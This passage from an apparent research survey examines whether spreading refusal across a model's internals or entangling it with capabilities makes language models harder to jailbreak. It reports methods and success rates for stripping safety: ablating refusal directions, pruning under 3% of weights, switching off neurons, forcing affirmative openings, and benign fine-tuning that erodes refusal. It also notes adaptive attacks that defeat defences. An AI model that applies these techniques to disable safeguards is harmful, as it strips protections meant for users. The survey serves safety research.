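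Another possible explanation is that heavier erasure makes a model more inclined to refuse anything suspicious. Over-refusal (last column) more than doubled between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. But this can't be the full explanation, because plain refusal training led to over-refusal of 39.5%, higher than at $p = 0.5$, and optimised text still worked 62% of the time.

Huang and colleagues checked whether refusal had spread. For each trained model, they recalculated the refusal direction, ranked the attention heads again and removed the top ones. The rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as heads were removed than it did in the original model. But the model had been trained to refuse with half its heads missing, so the test partly measures whether that training worked.

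Training also never applied dropout to the MLP blocks, which transferred much more refusal than attention did in Zong and colleagues' swapping experiments. Attention heads must still carry information about the request to the end of the prompt, but the model could have shifted more of the decision to refuse into the MLP blocks. Removing heads would then weaken refusal less, even if refusal as a whole had become more concentrated.

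In Coalson and Hong's tests on Gemma-2-2B, the average success rate of four attacks fell steadily from 54.8% to 1.2% over the first seven rounds. Each round increased both the number of directions and the amount of refusal training, so these results can't separate their effects on robustness.

The model also uses fewer directions than there were rounds. Coalson and Hong tested the ten directions from Llama-3 by adding each one to the activations on harmless requests. Five reduced compliance below 80%, and only three of those reduced it below 10%. On harmful requests, the first five directions were clearly active and the last five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have produced nonlinear ways of refusing that a search for directions can't find.

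Erasing all ten directions together raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1% in the fail-closed Llama-3, and to 97% in the version trained against one direction at a time. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that training produced real backups for refusal. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because its training included refusing with those directions removed. A fresh search found a single new direction whose removal made the fail-closed model answer 17% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original model.

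Coalson and Hong also switched off neurons that were important on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Three of the four original models they tested could be made to comply with at least 85% of harmful requests while losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. After fail-closed training, reaching that level of compliance reduced general accuracy by about 19%. This result is harder to explain by practice, because the training erased directions and not neurons.

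However, the directions didn't behave like independent checks under attack. Optimised text weakened all five active directions in Llama-3 by 10% to 15%. Genetic search and rewriting by an attacker model weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong stress that no attack fully suppressed all five, which supports the idea that some mechanisms survive. But each attack weakened all five together, as would be expected if they relied on the same earlier step to detect harm.

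The comparison between defences also suggests that a model may not need several directions to resist jailbreak prompts. After latent adversarial training, erasing the usual difference-in-means direction made Llama-3 answer 51.5% of harmful requests and Gemma-2-2B answer 56.5%. Both models still depended heavily on one direction, yet jailbreaks succeeded only 2.0% of the time against Llama-3 and 3.3% against Gemma-2-2B.

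Dependence on one direction clearly did matter, though, for one attack and model. A version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training remained highly vulnerable to the word-order attack, which succeeded 82% of the time and reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activity, the success rate fell to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Even so, the attack succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version, and never against the versions with DeepRefusal or latent adversarial training.

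A model can also have several refusal directions at the start of its answer but lack token depth, so that it fails once the answer has begun. When Coalson and Hong forced the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer, the fail-closed Llama-3 answered harmfully 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The Gemma and Qwen models did so at most 5.5% of the time, so the weakness isn't general.

### Repeated openings and a single refusal direction

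In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) asked why refusal lies along so few directions. One possible cause is that refusals in the training examples repeatedly begin the same way.

During training, the loss on the first token of a refusal pushes on the last layer's activation. For example $i$, whose refusal begins with token $r_i$, the gradient is

$$\mathbf{g}_i = -\mathbf{w}_{r_i} + W\mathbf{p}_i$$

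where $\mathbf{w}_{r_i}$ is the vector the network uses to score that token, $\mathbf{p}_i$ contains its current predictions for every token, and $W$ contains the scoring vectors of all tokens. If every refusal starts with "I", the first term is identical in every example, so all the examples push the activations in a similar direction.

A lemma makes this precise. Build a matrix $E$ with one row per training example, with a 1 in the column for the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. With $N$ examples, the squared entries add up to $N$. The matrix $E^{\top}E$ is diagonal and contains the number of times $c_k$ that each token $k$ appears, so the squared spectral norm of $E$ is the largest of these counts. The stable rank is therefore

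$$\operatorname{srank}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k = c_k/N$ is the frequency of token $k$. Eighty identical openings give a stable rank of 1, and 16 different openings used five times each give 16. If 40 of the 80 begin with "I" and the other 40 are all different, the stable rank is only 2, because the commonest token determines the result.

By this measure, the first tokens of ordinary refusals are highly concentrated. Qi and colleagues found that 96.1% of Llama-2's refusals began with stock openings. If the same share of refusals in a training set began with "I", the first-token stable rank would be only 1.04.

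The lemma applies to the training targets and guarantees nothing about the network's activations. Labunets therefore tested whether the effect carries over in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Without changing the model, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between 1 and 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings, including in the middle layers, where refusal is easiest to erase. At the last layer the rise soon levelled off because the model's own predictions stayed the same.

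In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different refusal openings from 1 to 16. Sixteen openings can't be divided evenly among 40 questions, so the highest possible first-token stable rank was 13.3. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions, then erased a refusal direction calculated from layer 8.

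With more varied openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and erasing the direction removed fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop in the refusal rate at any point was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

This experiment has an advantage over the larger studies as a test of cause and effect, because the questions and the starting refusal rate were the same and only the refusals differed. But it was small, and in both copies the effect of erasure peaked early and then shrank with more training, so the benefit of varied openings may not last.

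Labunets' comparison of the released OLMo checkpoints also weakens the evidence for a link between rank and vulnerability. Erasing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect after supervised fine-tuning than after the later stages of post-training. Yet the stable rank of the refusal activations was similar at all these stages, so something else must have made the later versions more vulnerable.

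More importantly for the hypothesis, Labunets measured resistance to ablation, not to jailbreak prompts. The results from latent adversarial training show that the two kinds of resistance can differ. Varied openings also raise the refusal dimension without necessarily involving more layers or heads. Labunets considers them unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Attacks aimed at the trained models

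A jailbreak found by searching against the original model might fail on the trained one only because the model has changed. Coalson and Hong avoided this problem for three attacks (optimised text, genetic search and rewriting by an attacker model) by rerunning each search on every model they tested. Huang and colleagues ran the published code for their attacks, all of which search against a target model, but they don't explicitly say that they repeated the searches after training. Xie and colleagues repeated the optimised-text attack with three random seeds, and it succeeded on average 3% of the time against DeepRefusal on Llama-3. They also don't explicitly say which model the search targeted.

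Coalson and Hong's retest mostly supports DeepRefusal's results against optimised text. Attacks of this kind succeeded between 1.5% and 11% of the time on the five main models. Rewriting by an attacker model, which Xie and colleagues hadn't tried, was more effective. It succeeded 26% of the time on the trained Gemma-2-9B, compared with 32% on the original model. Resistance to ablation also looked weaker than first reported. Erasing the trained Llama-3's own difference-in-means direction produced harmful answers 16% of the time, compared with 0.2% in Xie and colleagues' main results.

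Attackers can also retry a request with many random variations. Coalson and Hong generated up to 7,200 for each harmful request, mostly by changing individual characters. Fail-closed training cut the share of requests on which this eventually succeeded from 98% to 14% on Llama-2 and from 82% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, recovery training also brought it down to 12%, and DeepRefusal to 8%.

Rerunning a standard search is still a weaker test than designing an attack around the defence, and defences that stopped nearly all attacks on fixed tests have often failed against attacks designed for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks on one defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time with a search adapted to the defence. The paper also reports easily bypassing circuit breakers,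 a jailbreak defence that disrupts harmful activations. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a test by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half of the time against each of eight prompt-injection defences.

None of the three groups that trained models to spread refusal built a prompt attack specifically to defeat its own method. An obvious one would search for prompts that weaken all of a model's refusal directions together. The partial suppression that Coalson and Hong measured suggests that such a search could make some progress.

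## Safety entangled with capabilities

The other half of the hypothesis is that safety is harder to break when it is entangled with general abilities. Training a model to refuse along several directions doesn't tie refusal to anything else the model does, so someone who erased all of those directions might still have a fully capable model. "Entangled" can mean three things here, and each kind of entanglement could resist a different kind of attack.

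| Kind of entanglement | What it means | What it could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machinery | Refusal and ordinary abilities use the same weights, or the same directions in activation space | Crude removal of parts of the network |
| Shared understanding | The model relies on its general understanding to recognise harm | Prompts that disguise a request |
| Costly removal | Nobody can take out refusal without damaging abilities | Deliberate changes to weights or activations |

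Refusing a harmful request necessarily relies on some of the same understanding as answering it. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for five steps to commit a fraud. (This is a different group from the Wei and colleagues who proposed two reasons why prompt attacks work.) The model has to understand that the request is for a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then write a refusal. But it can understand the request without refusing it, so someone could remove the last step and keep the earlier ones.

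Shared understanding is the form of entanglement most directly relevant to jailbreak prompts. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did, but if a model used the same understanding to recognise harm as it uses to answer, it could refuse any disguised harmful request that it understood well enough to answer. This wouldn't stop an attack that leaves recognition intact and suppresses the decision to refuse, as the persona attack did in Chua and colleagues' measurements.

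If removing safety behavior from a model's weights also damages its capabilities, that is weak evidence that the model resists jailbreak prompts, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. The entanglement might matter indirectly if refusal and useful abilities shared directions in activation space, since a prompt that suppressed those directions could also make the answer worse. But Arditi and colleagues' results suggest little such overlap.

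### Why entanglement might protect safety or weaken it

Entangling safety with capabilities could protect a model from attackers who change its weights. They want a capable model that complies, and entanglement would make them choose between capability and compliance. But entanglement could also make safety easier to damage by accident, because people often fine-tune models for harmless reasons. If safety shares weights with the abilities they are training, they will disturb it too.

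A first-order approximation shows how both can be right. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ be a loss that is low when the model refuses as it should, with gradient $\mathbf{g}_{\text{safe}}$, and let $\mathbf{g}_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient for some new task. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on the task changes the safety loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\, \langle \mathbf{g}_{\text{safe}}, \mathbf{g}_{\text{task}} \rangle$$

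If safety and the task depend on separate weights, the inner product is zero and the training step doesn't affect safety. If they share weights, the inner product usually isn't zero, and training strengthens safety if the product is positive and erodes it if the product is negative. Entanglement therefore makes safety sensitive to later training, and whether this is bad depends on the training. Malicious fine-tuners will look for data that erodes safety, and well-meaning ones probably won't check whether their data does.

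Even if removing refusals would damage a model's capabilities, an attacker may not need to remove them. If developers added the refusals in post-training, a capable base model without them already existed, and for many open models anyone can download it. Wei and colleagues make this point about Llama-2 when they argue that publishing their work adds little risk. The attacker would still have to train the base model to follow instructions. Developers therefore probably have to build in safety during pretraining if it is to be inseparable from capabilities.

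### How safety can look both sparse and entangled

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how small a part of the Llama-2 chat models was responsible for safety alone. They scored every weight on how much refusals depended on it and, separately, on how much ordinary answers depended on it.

Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals made the 7-billion-parameter model lose its safety, but also lowered its average accuracy on six ability tests from 58% to about 35%. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 37.5% because three of the tests offer two choices and three offer four. By this measure, the model's safety was thoroughly entangled with its capabilities.

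Wei and colleagues then kept the weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. Removing less than 3% of the model's weights now made it comply with nearly all harmful requests, while accuracy stayed above 50%. They describe the loss of ability as mild, though a fall from 58% to 50% would erase about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

Their other version of the experiment is more convincing on this point. They removed directions from the weight matrices, again avoiding those that ordinary answers relied on. In one case the model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those with optimised text added, while its accuracy was still 58%. They needed to change fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%.

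Safety can be both entangled with capabilities and sparse in the same model. Suppose refusal depends on 100 weights, and 90 of them also matter for ordinary language. Safety looks entangled because 90% of its weights are shared, but a search for the smallest part that someone could remove will find the other 10, which makes it look sparse. If refusal needs all 100 weights, removing those 10 is enough to stop it. Entanglement therefore protects refusal from removal only if useful abilities also need every part of the model that refusal needs.

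Safety looks widespread when measured with probes, which distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy on more than half of the same model's attention heads. But removing the heads with the best probes isolated safety less effectively than excluding the weights needed for ordinary answers.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that safety and capabilities are entangled. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they treated the main directions of the weight change between the base model and the aligned one as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and tried to filter out the harmful part of the update.

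The filter did not separate gains in capability from added harm. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, unfiltered fine-tuning raised accuracy on school mathematics from 61% to 73% and raised a harmfulness rating from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. One filtered version scored 65% and 1.69, keeping about a third of the gain in mathematics and two-fifths of the added harm. A filter of the same size made from random directions arguably did better, with 64% and 1.57.

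They also measured how far different weight updates overlap. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top} Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The overlap score is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.02. Harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with mathematics training than with the update that aligned the model. If the model had a dedicated safety region, one would expect the reverse, since harmful fine-tuning and alignment both change safety, though in opposite directions.

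Wei and colleagues applied essentially the same formula instead to the directions that matter most in each layer's outputs. They found less overlap between safety and ability in MLP layers than in attention layers. This fits the block-swapping results of Zong and colleagues, in which MLP weights accounted for most of the refusal.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety isn't linearly separable from general learning. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that none of the directions that dominate an update are specific to safety. This kind of search could miss a small but decisive component. Wei and colleagues' first test also made safety look inseparable, and they isolated it only by subtracting what the model needed for ordinary answers.

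The same doubt applies to activations. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful prompts often shared their main directions with mathematics prompts about as much as with other harmful prompts. Yet Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with a single direction in models from the same two families. That direction may account for little of the variation in the activations, so a comparison of the main directions could miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues also read the activations at the last token the model had generated, while Arditi and colleagues read them just after the instruction.

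Wei and colleagues suggested that the sparsity of safety could be a built-in measure of how brittle a model is, and that making safety harder to isolate might make models safer. Much of the later interest in entanglement follows this reasoning. But they tested only Llama-2, so they couldn't check whether models with less sparse safety are more robust. Llama-2 is also an awkward example because, at least with its default system prompt, human-written jailbreaks almost never worked on it in Arditi and colleagues' comparison.

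Removing less than 1% of the weights made the model highly vulnerable to attacks that used optimised text or manipulated sampling settings, while its accuracy stayed above 53%. Resistance to these attacks seems to depend on an even smaller part of the network than ordinary refusal does.

### Safety lost in harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can quickly destroy refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two open models on 100 harmless general instructions. They also tried versions that they had first given extra refusal training. They tested refusal with plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak.

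| Model | Extra refusal examples | Harmful answers, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

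Safety clearly suffered more than ability, but Llama's loss of ability wasn't small. Its score on a four-choice test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which erased nearly a third of its margin over guessing. With low-rank adaptation, a gentler way to fine-tune, the same 100 examples lowered the three Llama versions' knowledge scores little, if at all, and the models gave harmful answers 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% of the time. With 5,000 examples, those rates rose to between 31% and 59%.

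Guo and colleagues argue that training on ordinary tasks disturbed safety because refusal depends on a narrow route through the last layers, which turns an internal representation of harm into a refusal, while general abilities have broader support. On their account, safety is fragile because it isn't entangled enough with those abilities, rather than because it is too entangled with them.

Their main evidence comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predictions change as its weights change. For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in one part of the final MLP block had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science answers.

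They also transplanted the final-layer activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. This shows very little about where in the network the damage occurred. The final activation almost completely determines the next token, so transplanting it would restore the preference regardless of where the damage was.

Recovery is better evidence that the model still has most of what it needs to refuse. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also note that starting the answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This is weaker evidence, because Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in base models.

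The sign of the inner product explains part of the damage. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, the version with 256 refusal examples still gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 83% for random examples.

Freezing the weights that refusal relies on doesn't protect it well against fine-tuning either. Wei and colleagues froze the two-thirds of Llama-2's weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples. The rate of harmful answers still reached 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the existing safety mechanism. If so, a safety mechanism that shares weights with useful abilities would still offer little protection against someone who can train the model.

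Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested the fragility argument more directly by varying the similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data, measured by a model's activations. They trained Llama-2 to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the harmfulness score was 44.7% with similar safety data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the scores were 39.0% and 35.7%.

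The gap reached about 10 points when safety examples were also mixed into the fine-tuning data. But when the fine-tuning data consisted of 100 harmful examples, the dissimilar safety data did slightly worse. Using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples gave a score of 32.3% after fine-tuning on general instructions, so adding safety data helped more than reducing the overlap. These results modestly support the view that overlap makes safety fragile.

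### Safety tied to language

Safety can also become entangled with properties other than competence. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026, *When Safety Speaks a Language*) examined whether models' safety features are tied to the language of the conversation. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate activations into features, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. In each layer, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language, then measured how closely the two sets aligned in direction.

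In the late layers, the average similarity was 0.30 in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen and about 0.1 in Gemma, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The amount of entanglement evidently differs between models of similar size.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar made Llama, Qwen and Gemma safer by switching off the features that predicted harmful answers in Hindi. The similarity between these features and the features for Hindi itself also predicted side effects. Llama and Qwen, where the similarity was above 0.5, often stopped writing in Hindi, while Gemma, where it was 0.04, mostly continued. Highly fluent answers made up 76% of Llama's answers, 79% of Qwen's and 95% of Gemma's.

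Another experiment replaced safety features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. The similarity between the two was 0.03 in Llama, 0.22 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. The share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 0.4 percentage points in Llama, 5 in Gemma and 61 in Qwen.

At least in the three models tested, changes to safety behavior tended to damage capabilities more when the two shared machinery. But these changes were meant to make the models safer, and entanglement makes a model harder to edit for defenders as well as attackers. The experiments also don't show whether Gemma is easier to jailbreak than the other two.

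Tying safety to language may even be a weakness, because if a model recognises harm partly by cues specific to English, its refusals may not carry over to other languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite earlier findings that models which refuse reliably in English give more harmful answers in other languages. Entanglement would help against jailbreak prompts only if safety drew on the model's understanding of a request, whatever form the request takes.

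### Putting safety into pretraining

Teaching safety during pretraining, while the model is learning everything else, comes closest to deliberately entangling safety with capabilities. The model then has no earlier version that is equally capable but lacks safety training for an attacker to restore.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way. They scored web text for harmfulness and had another model rewrite harmful pages to explain the risks, which produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses and lessons about ethics. They also inserted a tag into harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict the tag when text was becoming harmful.

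Attack success on standard safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss on general ability benchmarks, though over-refusal increased modestly. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to pretraining improved what it calls alignment priors, complemented post-training and had only a marginal effect on general abilities. However, adding safety with little loss of general ability doesn't imply that removing it would cause a large loss, so these figures don't show that safety became entangled with capabilities.

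Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, because they varied when the safety data was introduced. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced Maini and colleagues' data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until that point, each model saw only safe text. After pretraining, all the models went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals.

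Sam and colleagues used a search to optimise jailbreak prompts against each model. When the models generated answers in the usual way, the timing of the safety data made no noticeable difference to how often the attack worked. The comparison included the model that never saw the safety data, so adding that data to pretraining apparently did little against this attack. Timing mattered only when the models generated answers with SafeBeam, a search that discards continuations likely to lead to the harm tag. With SafeBeam, models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were much more robust. SafeBeam works somewhat like a filter, so this result is weaker evidence of the model's own resistance.

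The benefits were clearer after fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again on harmful requests. The safest model with ordinary generation had received safety data after 20% of pretraining, while the safest with SafeBeam had received it from the start. Maini and colleagues likewise report that when a model learns the harm tag only in fine-tuning, the association fails after further harmless fine-tuning.

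Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data may integrate more deeply once the model has stable representations of language and concepts, which would make it harder to remove. That would be entanglement, but they offer it as a hypothesis for future work. Inside the models, they measured how well a probe could separate safe text from harmful text. The separation was cleanest in the models trained with safety data from the start, but those models weren't the most robust with ordinary generation. An earlier start also means more safety data in total, which confounds the comparison, although the results didn't simply improve with the amount.

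In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also changed the pretraining data, but they did so by removing documents about biological topics that could help with weapons. The 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained on the remaining data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on related biology text. The researchers say this beat existing post-training methods by more than a factor of ten.

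This is probably the most impressive durability result for any change to training, but the protection comes from the absence of dangerous knowledge, not from entanglement. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, so the dangerous knowledge was easy to separate from the rest. The experiment also didn't test refusal, because the models had no instruction tuning.

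A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never learned, but a prompt can supply it. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in the prompt.

### Keeping safety away from capabilities

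If entanglement protects models, methods that deliberately keep safety apart from abilities should make them less robust. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, developed a method of this kind, with the aim of stopping safety training from damaging general abilities. They compute gradients on small sets of data for general abilities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and collect their directions as perpendicular unit vectors in a matrix $U$. They then remove those directions from every safety update:

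$$\tilde{\mathbf{g}}_{\text{safe}} = \mathbf{g}_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} \mathbf{g}_{\text{safe}}$$

To a first approximation, a step along $\tilde{\mathbf{g}}_{\text{safe}}$ leaves the model's loss on the ability data unchanged, and so does a small step in the opposite direction. In theory, then, undoing the safety update should not harm those abilities either.

Sun and colleagues did measure robustness to one jailbreak, an optimised-text attack on Qwen2.5-7B, and found no cost:

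| Safety training | Attack success, ordinary updates | Attack success, projected updates |
|---|---|---|
| Example refusals | 32% | 26% |
| Preferences between answers | 54% | 24% |

The original model's rate was 82%. Other safety tests gave mixed results. On StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests where higher scores mean safer responses, projection raised Qwen's score from 63.6 to 72.6 after preference training but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 97.7 to 85.9. Sun and colleagues call the jailbreak result an initial stress test and say that testing against adaptive and multi-turn attacks is still necessary.

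This is weak evidence against the idea that entanglement protects against jailbreak prompts. In the main preference-training experiments, $U$ contained only two directions, in a model with about 7 billion weights. The safety updates could still share mechanisms with abilities in every other direction, so projection may hardly have changed how entangled the model was. A better test would need to vary entanglement substantially and confirm the change before trying any jailbreaks.

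Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that separation weakened the safety effect, though they tested a temporary intervention on the activations, not training. When they restricted their Vietnamese experiment to safety features perpendicular to the language features, the model kept writing in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by only 12.4%, compared with 20.4% without the restriction.

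## Whether internal measurements predict which models break

One way to test the hypothesis is to train a model in a new way and then attack it. It takes less work to measure something inside each of several existing models and check whether the measurement predicts how often jailbreaks succeed. A few studies come close to doing this, but most of their evidence is about which prompts break a model, while the hypothesis is about which models break more often.

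To see the difference, write $v_{m,p}$ for the share of model $m$'s answers to jailbreak prompt $p$ that aren't refusals. This can be split into four parts:

$$v_{m,p} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{m,p}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much more often model $m$ breaks than the average model, and $b_p$ is how strong prompt $p$ is against models in general. The remainder, $c_{m,p}$, is model $m$'s particular weakness to prompt $p$.

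The claim that deep safety resists jailbreaks is about $a_m$. Suppose three prompts break one model 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and another model 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Their results correlate perfectly, yet the second model breaks 20 percentage points more often. Two other models could both break 40% of the time on average but be vulnerable to quite different prompts.

### How 150 similar models differ

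The largest relevant dataset comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from DataDecide, an existing collection of base models with 1 billion parameters. It covers 25 "data recipes" (selections of pretraining text), with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in random seed. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

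They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a classifier judged which answers were refusals. Twenty answers give a noisy estimate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation $r$ between two models by a measure of their reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

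The reliability $\rho$ of each model comes from comparing one half of its answers with the other half.

| What two models have in common | Corrected correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run therefore changed a model's weak points much more than new post-training did, and a different data recipe added little to that. The order of these effects was the same in all 25 recipes. Weak points changed even when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original random seed. The resulting models' weak points correlated at only 0.844 with the original's and with each other's. Tiny numerical differences between runs on graphics processors were apparently enough to cause this.

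Much of the correlation in the table comes from $b_p$, since some prompts are strong against nearly every model. Part of the test set combined 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests, so the researchers could subtract the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. The gap between pairs that share a pretraining run and pairs that don't then grew from 0.21 to 0.53. The researchers could also use a model's results on 50 random prompts to match it to the right one of the 75 pretraining runs 98% of the time.

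This also makes rankings of attacks unreliable. The same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

The average break rate behaved differently. Chang and colleagues estimated how much of its variance came from each stage of training:

| Source of variation in average break rate | Share of variance | 95% interval |
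|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The data recipe was the largest influence on how often a model broke, but it hardly affected which prompts broke it. Although all the models had the same safety training, about four-fifths of the variation came from pretraining. The intervals are wide, so the exact shares are uncertain.

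These shares limit how well an internal measurement could predict the break rates of such models. A measurement that depended only on the data recipe could have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 0.7, with the average break rate. One that also reflected the particular pretraining run could reach at most $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 0.9. The remaining variance depends on the order of the post-training examples.

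However, there wasn't much variation to predict. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically lay 3.4 points from its recipe's average, so the standard deviation across individual models was about 5 points. Ranking two recipes by testing one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the recipes' six-model averages.

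The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons. The classifier put the models' rate of failing to refuse at 52.8%, but a check against human labels put it at 27.8%, because the classifier missed many refusals on jailbreak prompts. Human labels on four of the models still showed that models from the same run agreed more closely.

Chang and colleagues did not estimate spread for any of the 150 models, that is, how many layers or attention heads contributed to refusal, so spread can't yet be compared with the models' break rates.

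### What the refusal direction predicts

In 12 models built from three pretraining runs, erasing each model's own refusal direction raised average compliance with plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%. Arditi and colleagues had found much the same in larger models.

Chang and colleagues then asked whether this direction explains why two models with the same data recipe break on different prompts. For each prompt they measured the projection $s$, which is how much of the refusal direction the model's activation contains. They compared the difference in projection between two models, $M$ and $O$, with the difference in break rate:

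$$\text{link} = -\,\mathrm{corr}_p\big(s_{M,p} - s_{O,p},\; v_{M,p} - v_{O,p}\big)$$

They also corrected this for noise. The link is positive if the model with the stronger refusal signal on a prompt is more likely to refuse it.

Across 72 pairs of models from 24 recipes, the link was 0.575 at layer 13 of 16, measured at the last token of the prompt, but only 0.306 at layer 11, measured one token earlier. The researchers chose layer 13 from an exploratory analysis of the main recipe before they looked at the other 24, so they didn't choose it for its result on those recipes.

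The usual method of selecting a refusal direction would have missed layer 13 because it considers only roughly the first 80% of a model's layers. That restriction makes sense for finding a direction whose erasure changes whether a model refuses. When used to predict which prompts a model will refuse, however, the method selected a layer where the link to refusal was about half as strong as at layer 13.

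Chang and colleagues checked whether layer 13 is so close to the output that the projection merely detects the model's decision early. They converted the layer-13 activation directly into token predictions and scored how strongly these favoured refusal words. This score had a weaker link of 0.349, and controlling for it lowered the projection's link only to 0.528.

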